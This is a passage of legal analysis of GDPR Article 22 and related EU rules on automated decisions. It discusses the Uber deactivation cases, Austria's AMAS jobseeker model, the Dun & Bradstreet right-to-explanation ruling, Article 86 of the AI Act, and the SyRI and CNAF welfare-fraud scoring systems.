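The court found only that Uber had not proved that the Krakow team did enough, not that the team had done nothing. Placing the burden of proof on Uber is sensible, since a driver in London has no means of finding out what an employee in Krakow looked at or for how long. It also limits what the ruling means for other companies, because a platform with the same procedure and better records might win.

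The weight the judges gave to contact with the driver is debatable. An investigator can study trip logs carefully without contacting the driver, just as a bank employee can refuse a loan on the papers alone. Article 22 also lists the chance to express a view among the safeguards for automated decisions, which suggests that a decision can be human without a hearing. In a fraud case, however, the driver is often the only person who can explain the data, so a reviewer who never asks does not have all the relevant data. For example, a long detour can look like an attempt to inflate the fare until the driver explains that the police had closed the road.

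### What the drivers won and lost

According to WageIndicator, the second Uber case dealt with drivers' average ratings and the systems that match drivers to passengers and set fares in advance, while the drivers in the Ola case asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the district court had judged whether such systems affected drivers significantly enough for Article 22 by considering how sensitive the data or inferences were, whether the effect was temporary or final, whether it influenced drivers' behaviour and how much money was at stake.

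On appeal, the judges granted most of the requests for information but refused one driver's request in the case about matching and fares. They also rejected Uber and Ola's claim that trade secrets justified withholding everything, since the companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

The drivers won, but the court held that the right to an explanation of an algorithm's logic exists only for decisions that fall under Article 22. The GDPR grants that information "at least in those cases", which could mean that Article 22 decisions are the minimum covered or the only ones. The judges conceded that the Dutch text allows the wider reading but found support for the narrow one in the English and French versions. Metikoš argues that the English and French versions are just as open to the wider reading. He points out that in 2020 Austria's data protection authority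 granted a request for such information about a decision that was not solely automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that can show real human involvement does not have to explain the algorithm to the driver.

The drivers did not get their information quickly after winning the case. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). At that rate, €584,000 corresponds to 146 days of delay. The penalties concerned two drivers, one Portuguese and one British. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* identifies the court as the Amsterdam District Court and quotes the drivers' lawyer, who said that Uber had so far refused to obey the order.

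### Three groups of jobseekers

Austria's public employment service began in 2016 to develop a statistical model called AMAS, short for the German for "labour market opportunities assistance system". The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, describes how it worked. For each jobseeker, the model calculated the probability of being in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used ten kinds of information:

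- age group, sex and group of countries of origin;
- education, occupational group and previous career;
- health impairments and care duties;
- the regional labour market and the time since the person registered with the service.

The result put the jobseeker in a group with high, medium or low chances. The model did not include motivation, addiction, debts or housing.

The service wanted to concentrate its support on the middle group, where it expected to achieve the most. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press report, people in the low group could still use 90 to 95 percent of the support measures but not expensive specialist training. The label might change little for most of them, but it could prevent someone who needed that training from returning to work.

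The service's caseworkers, called advisers, kept the final say. Under internal guidelines, they had to treat the score as a starting point, discuss it with the jobseeker and then settle on a support plan. If the jobseeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to note this in the plan. After a pilot, the service intended to make the model compulsory for all advisers from 1 January 2021.

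### The ban and five years in court

The data protection authority opened an investigation on its own initiative and in August 2020 banned the processing from 1 January 2021, unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. It gave two main reasons. First, profiling produces new information about a person, so a statute has to authorise it expressly, and the Employment Service Act did not. Second, the authority considered the scoring an automated decision under Article 22. It accepted that the guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but thought the guidelines too weak because they did not bind the service and nobody outside it could check whether staff followed them. Short consultations might also lead advisers to adopt the score routinely.

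In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and found that the guidelines, instructions and training ruled out such decisions. The court treated whether advisers might adopt scores routinely as a separate question about how well the service supervised its staff. On that approach, a system with good rules falls outside Article 22, whatever advisers do in practice.

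The authority appealed. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It disagreed with the authority about the general legal basis, holding that a statute that clearly describes the service's task and lists the data is enough for ordinary processing, even of health data. But it applied the SCHUFA reasoning to Article 22 and overturned the lower court. It held that Article 22 still applies when an adviser has the final say if the score largely determines the jobseeker's group. Guidelines and training might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but they did not rule out that the score was decisive.

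Because of this distinction, the lower court needed to establish which other factors advisers considered and how much those factors counted, but it had not done so. Those facts would probably decide the case, because the judges saw nothing in the Employment Service Act that permitted automated decisions of this kind. They left open only whether some other legal rule might permit them. They sent the case back and required an oral hearing.

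On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the employment service again, this time after looking at the advisers' work in more detail. PPC Land quotes its finding that advisers were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score in individual cases. They always interviewed the jobseeker before making an assessment, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a specialist in their regional office to check a result that looked wrong. The service also tracked how often advisers changed a classification, so it could step in if an adviser accepted every one.

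Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, which left the authority only an extraordinary one. By then the employment service had little use for its victory. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that it had to delete everything connected with the model in autumn 2020 and so lost almost all of the about €2.5 million it had invested. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news report, quotes him as saying that the service will not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations.

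### Both cases against the test

| Element | Uber's deactivations | Austrian jobseeker model |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Uber said that its team investigated every case but did not prove that this was more than a formality | Advisers could change the classification, and the software could not change it back |
| Competence | Uber named a specialised team, which proves little by itself | Training, an explanation of each classification and a specialist to consult |
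| All relevant data | The driver's own account was missing | An interview came first, and advisers could consider motivation, debts and housing |
| Real influence | No examples or figures of cases that turned on a conversation with the driver | The court saw no sign that advisers treated the score as decisive; the service tracked corrections |

Uber fails on the last two elements and did not prove the first two. The Austrian model comfortably satisfies the first three, at least on the court's findings, and also meets the additional demand for instructions. Advisers learned which facts the model left out. For example, it sorted education into only three levels, so an adviser had to ask about any more specific qualification.

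There is less evidence about real influence. The Amsterdam court held the lack of examples against Uber, while the Vienna court relied partly on finding "no indications" that advisers would use the score as a decisive factor despite their instructions. The two approaches are compatible because the Austrian service had shown the court an elaborate procedure and Uber had not. But a procedure shows what advisers ought to do. It would be more useful to know how often advisers in the pilot moved someone to another group, and in which direction. Because the data has been deleted, it may no longer be possible to work that out.

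Even frequent, serious conversations would not fully settle the matter. Suppose an adviser talks to a 54-year-old warehouse worker for half an hour, starting from the "low chances" result on her screen. She listens carefully, hears nothing dramatic and leaves him in the low group. Without the score, she might have placed him in the middle one. Her involvement fits the guidelines' description quite well, but the score has largely determined the result. The Supreme Administrative Court had this possibility in mind when it distinguished "not exclusively" from "not decisively".

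In the 2025 ruling, the court treated the advisers' real powers as a sufficient answer to both questions. That is defensible for a system with interviews, training and monitoring, but would be much less convincing for an office where advisers have five minutes per person. When the data protection authority cited expert reports on automation bias, the court pointed to the service's precautions, though it had no measurement of whether they worked.

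### How a reviewer can cost people their rights

Once a human takes a meaningful part in a decision, Article 22's prohibition and safeguards no longer apply and, on the Amsterdam court's reading, neither does the right to an explanation of the logic. A company can therefore reduce its obligations by adding a reviewer, and Article 22 gives it little reason to make that reviewer effective unless someone checks whether the review is meaningful.

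Adding a human check can take little staff time. If a platform deactivates 1,000 drivers' accounts a week and an employee spends two minutes confirming each one, the work takes about 33 hours, less than one full-time job. The drivers would see the same message as before. They would need to know what the employee did in those two minutes to find out whether they still had rights under Article 22.

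Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing because it makes a system sound safe without specifying what the human does. They expect that most AI deployments will involve some human and so fall outside the GDPR's protection. This overstates the loss, because people can obtain a copy of their data whether or not a decision is automated, and the rest of the GDPR continues to apply. The Amsterdam court ordered Uber to give the drivers access to the data behind the deactivations so that they could check it. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho for failing to verify the accuracy of their automated decisions about riders and the data behind them.

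Defenders of the present rule can also reply that a nominal reviewer is not a loophole, because courts look at how the decision was actually made. Both disputes support this reply. Uber's reference to its Krakow team failed as a defence, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that a purely formal separation between the score and the adviser's decision makes no difference. The guidelines have warned controllers about token reviewers since 2018, and a company that relies on one risks having made thousands of prohibited decisions.

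This reply is legally correct, but it helps only people whose case reaches a court or an authority. The Uber drivers had a union and a specialist lawyer, and Uber still did not hand over the information on time. Austrian jobseekers were luckier, because the authority acted before the compulsory rollout and without waiting for a complaint. Most people who receive a standard refusal have neither that kind of support nor an authority that acts unprompted. They also have less information than the organisation, which knows how many results its reviewers changed but need not publish the number.

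A different problem arises when the human review is real. The Austrian jobseeker who has spoken to an adviser has already been heard by a person who can change the outcome, which is much of what Article 22 would give her. Each office also had an ombudsman for complaints. The law reasonably does not require a second human to check the first. But she may still want to know why the model rated her chances as low, especially if the adviser started from that rating. Metikoš therefore prefers the wider Austrian reading of the right to an explanation, which would cover an algorithm that plays a crucial supporting role. The AI Act has since added a separate right to an explanation for certain high-risk decisions.

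### Platform workers get a stronger rule

For one group, platform workers, the EU has changed the incentive. The Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, covers people who work through digital platforms in the EU, such as drivers and food couriers, including the self-employed. They number about 43 million, according to the Datenschutzbehörde's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of Austria's data protection authority.

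The directive's rules on automated decisions apply to systems that take *or support* decisions with a significant effect on the worker, so the rules still apply when an employee takes the final decision. The worker can ask for an oral or written explanation and can have a human review the decision. The platform has two weeks to answer a request for review. If it restricts, suspends or terminates an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the measure takes effect.

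The directive also makes human involvement mandatory. Only a human may decide to suspend or terminate an account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, and those people need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them against dismissal or other punishment for overriding a decision, for example by reinstating a driver. The GDPR gives reviewers no such protection.

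These rules would have changed the argument in the case of the four deactivated drivers. Under the GDPR, Uber tried to prove that its Krakow team had done real work, because this would have taken the case outside Article 22. Under the directive, Uber would have to prove the same thing just to show that the deactivation was lawful, and it would still have to give the drivers reasons and a review. A platform could try to satisfy the rule by having an employee confirm every case in two minutes, but workers would keep these rights, and the written reasons might reveal how little the employee had considered.

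The directive also bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. Data protection authorities supervise these rules and can impose fines in the GDPR's higher range. The Datenschutzbehörde warns that the rules will work only if it has enough staff and money to enforce them.

These protections depend on the type of work and where it takes place. They can help a driver in Lisbon but not one in London, although drivers from both Portugal and the UK relied on the GDPR in Amsterdam. Jobseekers and loan applicants still depend on Article 22.

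Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In Austria, the responsible ministry was still discussing a draft Platform Work Act with interested parties when the authority's report went to press in March 2026. Because a directive is addressed to states, a driver generally cannot enforce the new rights in court against a private platform until national law contains them.

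## The refused phone contract: what explanation and challenge a person can get

To object to an automated decision, a person has to know what went into it. The SCHUFA ruling brought credit scores under Article 22 of the GDPR but did not settle how much an agency must explain. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute about a mobile phone contract for €10 a month.

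### A credit check and five years of enforcement

An Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer whom the judgment calls CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

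D&B had told CK that it calculated her score by giving certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from this how D&B had arrived at her score, and that D&B had infringed the GDPR. The ruling became final, but D&B sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, nevertheless decided that D&B had met its obligations. CK challenged the city's decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna.

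That court asked an expert what D&B would have to hand over. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said D&B should also supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether it had applied the same rule to everyone.

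The Vienna judges had reason to want proof, because D&B's explanation apparently described a different assessment from the one that led to the refusal. The information D&B gave CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on a profile that classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court referred the case to the CJEU in February 2022. The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her case in Austria.

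### What the company has to explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to learn that an automated decision under Article 22 exists and what consequences it may have, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". "Meaningful" is "useful" in the Dutch version and "relevant" in the Romanian, while the German and English words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them.

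The judges gave more weight to the purpose of the right. Article 22(3) lets people express their view and contest an automated decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The CJEU therefore held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result in their own case. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form.

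A complex formula alone is not enough, nor is a detailed account of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU therefore asked for less disclosure than the Viennese expert, since D&B does not necessarily have to reveal its algorithm, but for more explanation, since D&B has to describe its method in words that CK can follow.

The word "actually" matters most for CK. D&B must give her access to the profile it produced for the operator. If this differed from the result D&B had told her, D&B must also explain how it arrived at that profile.

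The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation, since a company could make one up. The CJEU answered only part of this question. CK can check the accuracy of her own data through the ordinary right of access, but the judges did not give her a right to proof that the explanation is true. This gap is serious because the case began with a misleading explanation. She would need an authority or a court to compare the company's account with its records.

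### Three answers to one applicant

Suppose a credit agency estimates the risk that a woman will stop paying her phone bill, and the phone company refuses everyone with a risk above 15 percent. Her file shows one unpaid debt, two house moves in the past three years and four years with a bank account. The model puts her risk at 23 percent. The debt, however, belongs to another person with the same name. When she asks for an explanation, the agency could send one of three answers:

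- A formula: risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3.0 + 1.6 × unpaid debts + 0.3 × house moves − 0.1 × years with a bank account.
- A list of factors: the agency considered her payment history, her residential history and her banking history.
- A statement of how different data would have changed the result: without the unpaid debt, her risk would have been 6 percent and the company would have accepted her.

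The formula on its own fails the CJEU's test, though it contains the most information. A consumer adviser with both the formula and her data could recalculate the 23 percent and see that the debt accounts for most of the excess. The agency may still attach the formula for people who can use it.

The list is easy to read but gives her almost no information about how the agency used her data. It resembles D&B's remark about equal weighting, which the Austrian court had already found inadequate. The agency could probably fix the list by adding what the file records under each heading and which entry counted most against her, so that she would see a debt she does not recognise.

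The third answer is what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find this kind of answer sufficiently transparent and intelligible. It would lead the woman to the error, but only because the agency chose to vary the debt. The agency could also truthfully write that she would have passed with no house moves, or with ten years of banking history instead of four. Her risk would have been 14 percent in either case. She might then blame her moves and never learn that the debt mattered.

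An answer that covers only the moves should fail, because the ruling also requires that she can understand which of her data the agency used. But the CJEU did not say how many variations a company must describe or who chooses them. The choice is especially sensitive where an honest answer would expose the company. The Viennese expert mentioned date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind D&B's factors. If an agency's model did use sex, the most useful explanation for a rejected woman might be that it would have accepted a man with the same file, but an agency is unlikely to volunteer this.

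*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) also argues that organisations have little reason to supply evidence against their own decisions. It finds counterfactuals and other common explanation methods of limited value to people who want to contest a decision. Researchers developed many of these methods for recourse, which means telling someone what to change to get a better result next time. That could help a customer who was refused because of an unpaid loan, but one who was refused because of a wrong entry in their file needs a correction and a new decision.

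Huang (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, defines contestability as having enough information to demand that the organisation revoke its decision. The agency could give the woman that information in two sentences, by listing the three entries in her file and telling her that the debt raised her risk most and that she would have passed without it. This answer would also comply with the ruling.

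### Who weighs a trade secret

Austrian law supported D&B's defence. Paragraph 4(6) of the Austrian data protection act excluded access, as a rule, where it would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule because, as in the SCHUFA case, a national parliament cannot decide in advance how the competing interests balance.

A company that considers some of the information secret must now give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might. Disclosure can be partial, but under recital 63 it should not be refused entirely.

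This is a fair compromise in principle. A competitor could copy a scoring method that D&B had spent years developing, and applicants who knew every threshold could adjust their applications. Neither concern justifies refusing to tell a woman that the agency has recorded a debt in her name. The authority's staff are bound to secrecy, so a company risks little by showing them how it scores people.

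In practice the procedure favours the company, which can easily claim secrecy while the applicant waits for someone else to examine the claim. She may also have to trust a judge's assessment of documents she never sees. SCHUFA has since published its points system, so at least one large agency has decided it can do business without keeping the weights secret.

### The dispute of 2017

Before this ruling, lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it did, before the GDPR took effect. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it did not. Only recital 71, which is not binding, mentions an explanation of an individual decision, and the legislators had left it out of Article 22. Article 15 uses the same words as the articles on general privacy notices, which companies give people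 before making any decision about them. Wachter and her colleagues therefore concluded that people could learn how a system works in general but not why it had decided against them.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that the GDPR does contain a right to explanation because information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her rights, including the right to contest. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that even a firm legal right might do little for people without the time or expertise to use it, so they put more hope in better system design, impact assessments and outside scrutiny.

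The CJEU rejected the conclusion of Wachter and her colleagues. It found the right in Article 15, used recital 71 to interpret that article and reasoned from the purpose of the information, much as Selbst and Powles had. Wachter and Mittelstadt can still claim some influence on the outcome. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that they popularised counterfactual explanations in a 2018 paper with Chris Russell, and the CJEU's suggestion to the Vienna court closely follows that idea.

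The ruling does not remove Edwards and Veale's doubt, because a court can declare that a right exists without making it useful. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars are also sceptical because the GDPR's rules cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The CJEU's answer likewise concerns only decisions under Article 22, so it did not resolve the disagreement between the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which limits the right to such decisions, and commentators who read "at least in those cases" more widely.

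### Models that nobody can fully explain

Some engineers would object that the CJEU demands the impossible, because nobody can explain in plain words how a large neural network reaches a result. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) distinguishes models that a trained person can read, such as the formula in the example above, from "black boxes" with many layers of calculation. Engineers use additional tools to explain black boxes. One of them, LIME, builds a simpler model that approximates the complex one for cases close to the applicant's, then shows which factors matter in the simpler model. If the approximation is poor, the company will be describing principles that its real model did not apply.

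*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) describes such opacity as a threat both to explainable AI and to the legal protection of privacy. The CJEU nevertheless held that a system's complexity does not release the company from its duty to explain. A company that cannot explain a model's results should therefore not let the model decide alone.

Replacing a complex model with a simple one could mean refusing contracts to some people who would have paid, if the complex model predicts better. The size of the loss depends on what the model is used for.

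Counterfactuals partly solve this problem. A company can change one entry in an applicant's file, run the same model again and report the new result. It doesn't need to understand the model's inner workings, and the answer describes the real model rather than an imitation. However, the company has to keep the version of the model that made the decision, and the method becomes unreliable if the system can produce different results from identical data. The answer is also incomplete, including for the applicant with the wrong debt.

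Górski doubts that better technical explanations would solve the problem and calls the present practice a "regulatory fiction". He gives the example of a 55-year-old who learns that his age contributed 40 percent to a refusal, or that the lender would have approved him at 50 or younger. Both statements could be accurate, but he cannot become younger, and he still would not know whether the lender was allowed to count his age against him. Górski wants companies to also justify the decision by legal and social standards.

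He is right that a cause is not a justification. But if a person could demand only reasons, an employee could more easily write a respectable justification afterwards without knowing what the software did. CK received an account that sounded harmless and did not match the refusal. She needed to know what D&B had done before anyone could judge whether it was justified.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

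Article 86 of the AI Act gives a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that a human makes with a machine's help. It applies if a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

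She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could ask what the ranking software contributed and what the recruiter added. This would fill much of the gap the Amsterdam court left, because an employer could not avoid the duty to explain by showing that the recruiter had played a real part in the decision.

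The Act does not prescribe a technique for explaining decisions. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the Act's requirements. It covers the information a method can extract from a model, but not how a company presents that information to people. A company could therefore use the highest-ranked method and still send a rejected applicant a letter they cannot understand.

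Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Since the CJEU's ruling, Article 15 of the GDPR will often provide it for solely automated decisions. In consumer lending, Górski argues, Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence. It lets borrowers ask for a comprehensible explanation of the credit check, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. According to SmarterArticles, the provision has applied since 20 November 2026 and requires only that automated processing is "involved" in the check. Borrowers therefore keep this right even if a bank employee takes part.

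The directive would not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract paid month by month is not a credit agreement. She would still rely mainly on Article 15. If that failed because an employee had really examined her application, she could turn to Article 86. Under the GDPR she asked D&B, which calculated the score, but under Article 86 she would have to ask the deployer that takes the decision, apparently the phone operator. The operator might reply that it only bought a score and never used the AI system itself.

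The date from which Article 86 applies is also open to argument. It falls under the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. A rejected applicant can argue that Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter and already applies. A deployer can reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect. Until a court decides, people cannot count on an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027.

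| | Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can invoke it | The data subject | A person affected who considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Against whom | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The deployer that takes the decision |
| Which decisions | Solely automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect; whether others count is disputed | Decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including those a person takes with the system's help |
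| Which systems | Any automated processing of personal data | High-risk systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure |
| What the explanation covers | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and the result | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Limits | Trade secrets and other people's data, weighed case by case | Exceptions in EU or national law; gives way where other EU law provides the right |
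| Starting date | May 2018 | Formally August 2026; arguably not usable before December 2027 |

Despite these gaps, a person in the EU has more ways to understand or challenge a decision than people in some other large jurisdictions. India's data protection act entitles people to a summary of their data and its processing, but not to any information about a decision, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

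### The Bulgarian phone bills

The first attempt to have the CJEU interpret Article 86 also came from a phone contract dispute. In case C-806/24, Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argues that the company's automatic calculation of fees falls under Article 86. In November 2024 the Sofia District Court referred 17 questions, which appear in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025).

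The Sofia court asks whether customers may learn which algorithm calculates their invoices and whether a judge may demand the source code. It also asks whether lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must take part in such systems. Seven of the questions concern only consumer law, such as the compensation a company may charge when a contract ends early.

The case (C-806/24) is a poor test of Article 86. The article did not yet apply when the Sofia court asked its questions, and Annex III does not list billing. Software that multiplies minutes by a fixed tariff may not be an AI system. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) still treated the case as undecided in May 2026 and wrote that it could not succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet".

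In July 2025 the Sofia court sent another request in the dispute between Yettel and the same customer. The CJEU rejected it in December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had not supplied enough information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). That order does not decide C-806/24.

A more useful answer could come from a Bulgarian dispute between two insurers, in which a court expert used software to prepare a report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending. One of the case's ten questions is whether national courts may ask the CJEU about provisions that have entered into force but do not yet apply. If so, the CJEU could clarify Article 86 before the postponed rules take effect.

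### What a person can achieve by contesting

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes Margot Kaminski, who calls the safeguards in Article 22(3) of the GDPR "a version of algorithmic due process". These safeguards apply to decisions under the contract and consent exceptions, but the CJEU did not examine which exception, if any, covered D&B's assessment of CK.

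The company must at least let the person object, and someone with real power to change the result must consider the objection. Article 12 of the GDPR normally gives the company a month to tell her what it has done about her request, and it can take two more if the matter is complex. Many people who need a phone will have gone to another provider by then.

Article 22(3) does not require the company to suspend the decision during the review. It also sets no standard for judging the objection and does not specify whether the reviewer must give reasons. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision "reached after such assessment", which suggests that the person should learn why the company confirmed a refusal. But once an employee has properly reviewed the case, the new decision is no longer solely automated, so on the Amsterdam court's narrow reading, the Article 15 right to an explanation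 would not cover it. Borrowers are in a slightly better position because the Consumer Credit Directive expressly lets them request a review of both the credit assessment and the lender's decision.

An objection's chances depend largely on what went wrong. The woman with the same name as a debtor has the easiest case. She can prove that the debt is not hers, have it corrected and ask for a new calculation, which would put her at 6 percent. If she suspects that the model treats women worse than men, she would need other applicants' results as well as her own file. The company can withhold those results until an authority or court has weighed the other applicants' privacy against her claim.

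A third woman might have no debt but have moved house five times in three years because her employer kept transferring her. She has two years of banking history, and her risk comes to 15.4 percent, just over the limit. The data are correct and the company has applied its rule consistently. She can explain the moves, and a sensible reviewer might accept her, but the GDPR does not oblige a phone company to make an exception. Her right to contest the decision entitles her only to a hearing, and she can use it only if she knows there was a decision to contest.

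## Welfare fraud scoring: people selected without a formal decision

A welfare agency can select someone for a fraud check without refusing or cutting any benefit, and that person may never learn that software ranked them as a risk. By contrast, a phone company that turns a customer away at least tells them. Associations have led lawsuits over this kind of ranking in the Netherlands and France.

### How SyRI produced a risk report

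SyRI, short for the Dutch for "system risk indication", linked government files to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. It grew out of older projects, one of which used water consumption in 65 municipalities to check how people on social assistance really lived. SyRI itself got a statutory basis in 2014. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that ended its use, describes the procedure:

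1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the minister of social affairs to run a project. They could supply up to 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, debts and benefits.
2. A separate agency merged the files and replaced names and addresses with codes.
3. Software compared the files with a risk model. Each indicator of possible fraud earned points, and improbable indicators earned more. A total above a preset threshold produced a potential hit.
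4. The agency restored the names behind the hits and sent the data to an inspectorate, whose analysts removed false positives and chose the cases worth investigating.
5. The minister issued a risk report on each of those people to the participating bodies and, on request, to the police and prosecutors.

One example from the legislative history was a person who rented several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registered several vehicles within a short time. That person might be committing fraud or repairing cars as a hobby.

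A risk report could stay in a register for two years. The minister announced each project in the Government Gazette, and people could ask whether the register contained a report on them. But nobody had to tell them if it did, so a resident would have needed to suspect there was a report before asking about it.

### Why the court relied on private life

On 5 February 2020 the court struck down the SyRI rules for violating Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the state to interfere with it only where necessary in a democratic society.

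The judges accepted that fraud threatens public support for social security and that there was a pressing need to combat it. They also held that using risk profiles is not unlawful in itself. But they ruled against the State on proportionality, largely because it had kept the risk model secret to prevent people from adapting their behaviour to it. The State said SyRI was a simple decision tree that did not learn by itself, but it gave the judges no way to check this.

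Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out bias. The State had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that SyRI would link fraud to low socio-economic status or an immigrant background. The analysts' check for false positives did not remove this concern, because the State did not disclose how they made their selection either. There was also no independent body that checked beforehand whether a project needed all the data it combined.

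The claimants also argued that a risk report was a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court agreed that a report significantly affected the person, even though it might not lead to an investigation and could not be the sole basis for a sanction. It did not decide whether the report was a solely automated decision or whether an exception applied, because it could resolve the case under Article 8 of the Convention.

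This made the claimants' task easier. Under Article 22, the State could have pointed to its analysts, much as Uber pointed to its team in Krakow, and the outcome might have depended on how carefully they worked. Under Article 8 of the Convention, the analysts' involvement was only one safeguard among several. But the ruling removed only the rules specific to SyRI. Dutch agencies kept their general power to exchange data to fight fraud, and a more transparent scoring system might have passed the court's test.

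### The French score

France has a more open system. Its national family benefits fund, CNAF, oversees 101 local offices that pay 13.8 million households each month, and calculates a monthly risk score for every recipient. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains the version in use since January 2026. The score estimates the likelihood that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. CNAF derived the score's weights from 12,000 randomly selected files that its staff had checked, 18 percent of which contained such an overpayment.

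The score combines two formulas. One has 17 variables and covers the period before France began to prefill claimants' income declarations, which happened nationwide in March 2025. The other has 11 variables, covers the period since then and will replace the first completely in March 2027. Each characteristic multiplies the odds of a large overpayment, meaning the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there is not. Here are two invented couples under the newer formula:

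| Variable | Couple A | Couple B |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Both work: 0.8 | One has no job: 1.3 |
| Child over 19 at home | No: 1 | Yes: 2.1 |
| Total benefits per month | Under €200: 1 | €200 to €1,400: 1.8 |
| Top-up for low-paid workers | None: 1 | Over €250 a month: 2.6 |
| Income | At least twice the minimum wage: 0.4 | Between 0.6 and 1 times the minimum wage: 1 |
| Combined multiplier | 0.32 | 12.8 |

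If the couples are otherwise alike, B's odds are about 40 times A's. B has more opportunities to make a mistake because it receives larger benefits under more complicated rules and has more changes to report, but none of its characteristics is a sign of dishonesty.

### What critics object to and how the fund replies

Critics mainly object that the score directs inspectors towards poor people. CNAF concedes that it targets low-income households more than well-off ones, but says this is unavoidable because many benefits depend on income. It adds that households with no income would face more checks under random selection.

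CNAF also uses the model only to find overpayments, although officials make mistakes in both directions and claimants often miss money they are owed. CNAF justifies this with its finding that 60 percent of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 percent of underpayments. That is a good reason to look for overpayments first, but it does not rule out a second score for the remaining underpayments. CNAF already uses its data to find people who may be missing out on the top-up for low-paid workers.

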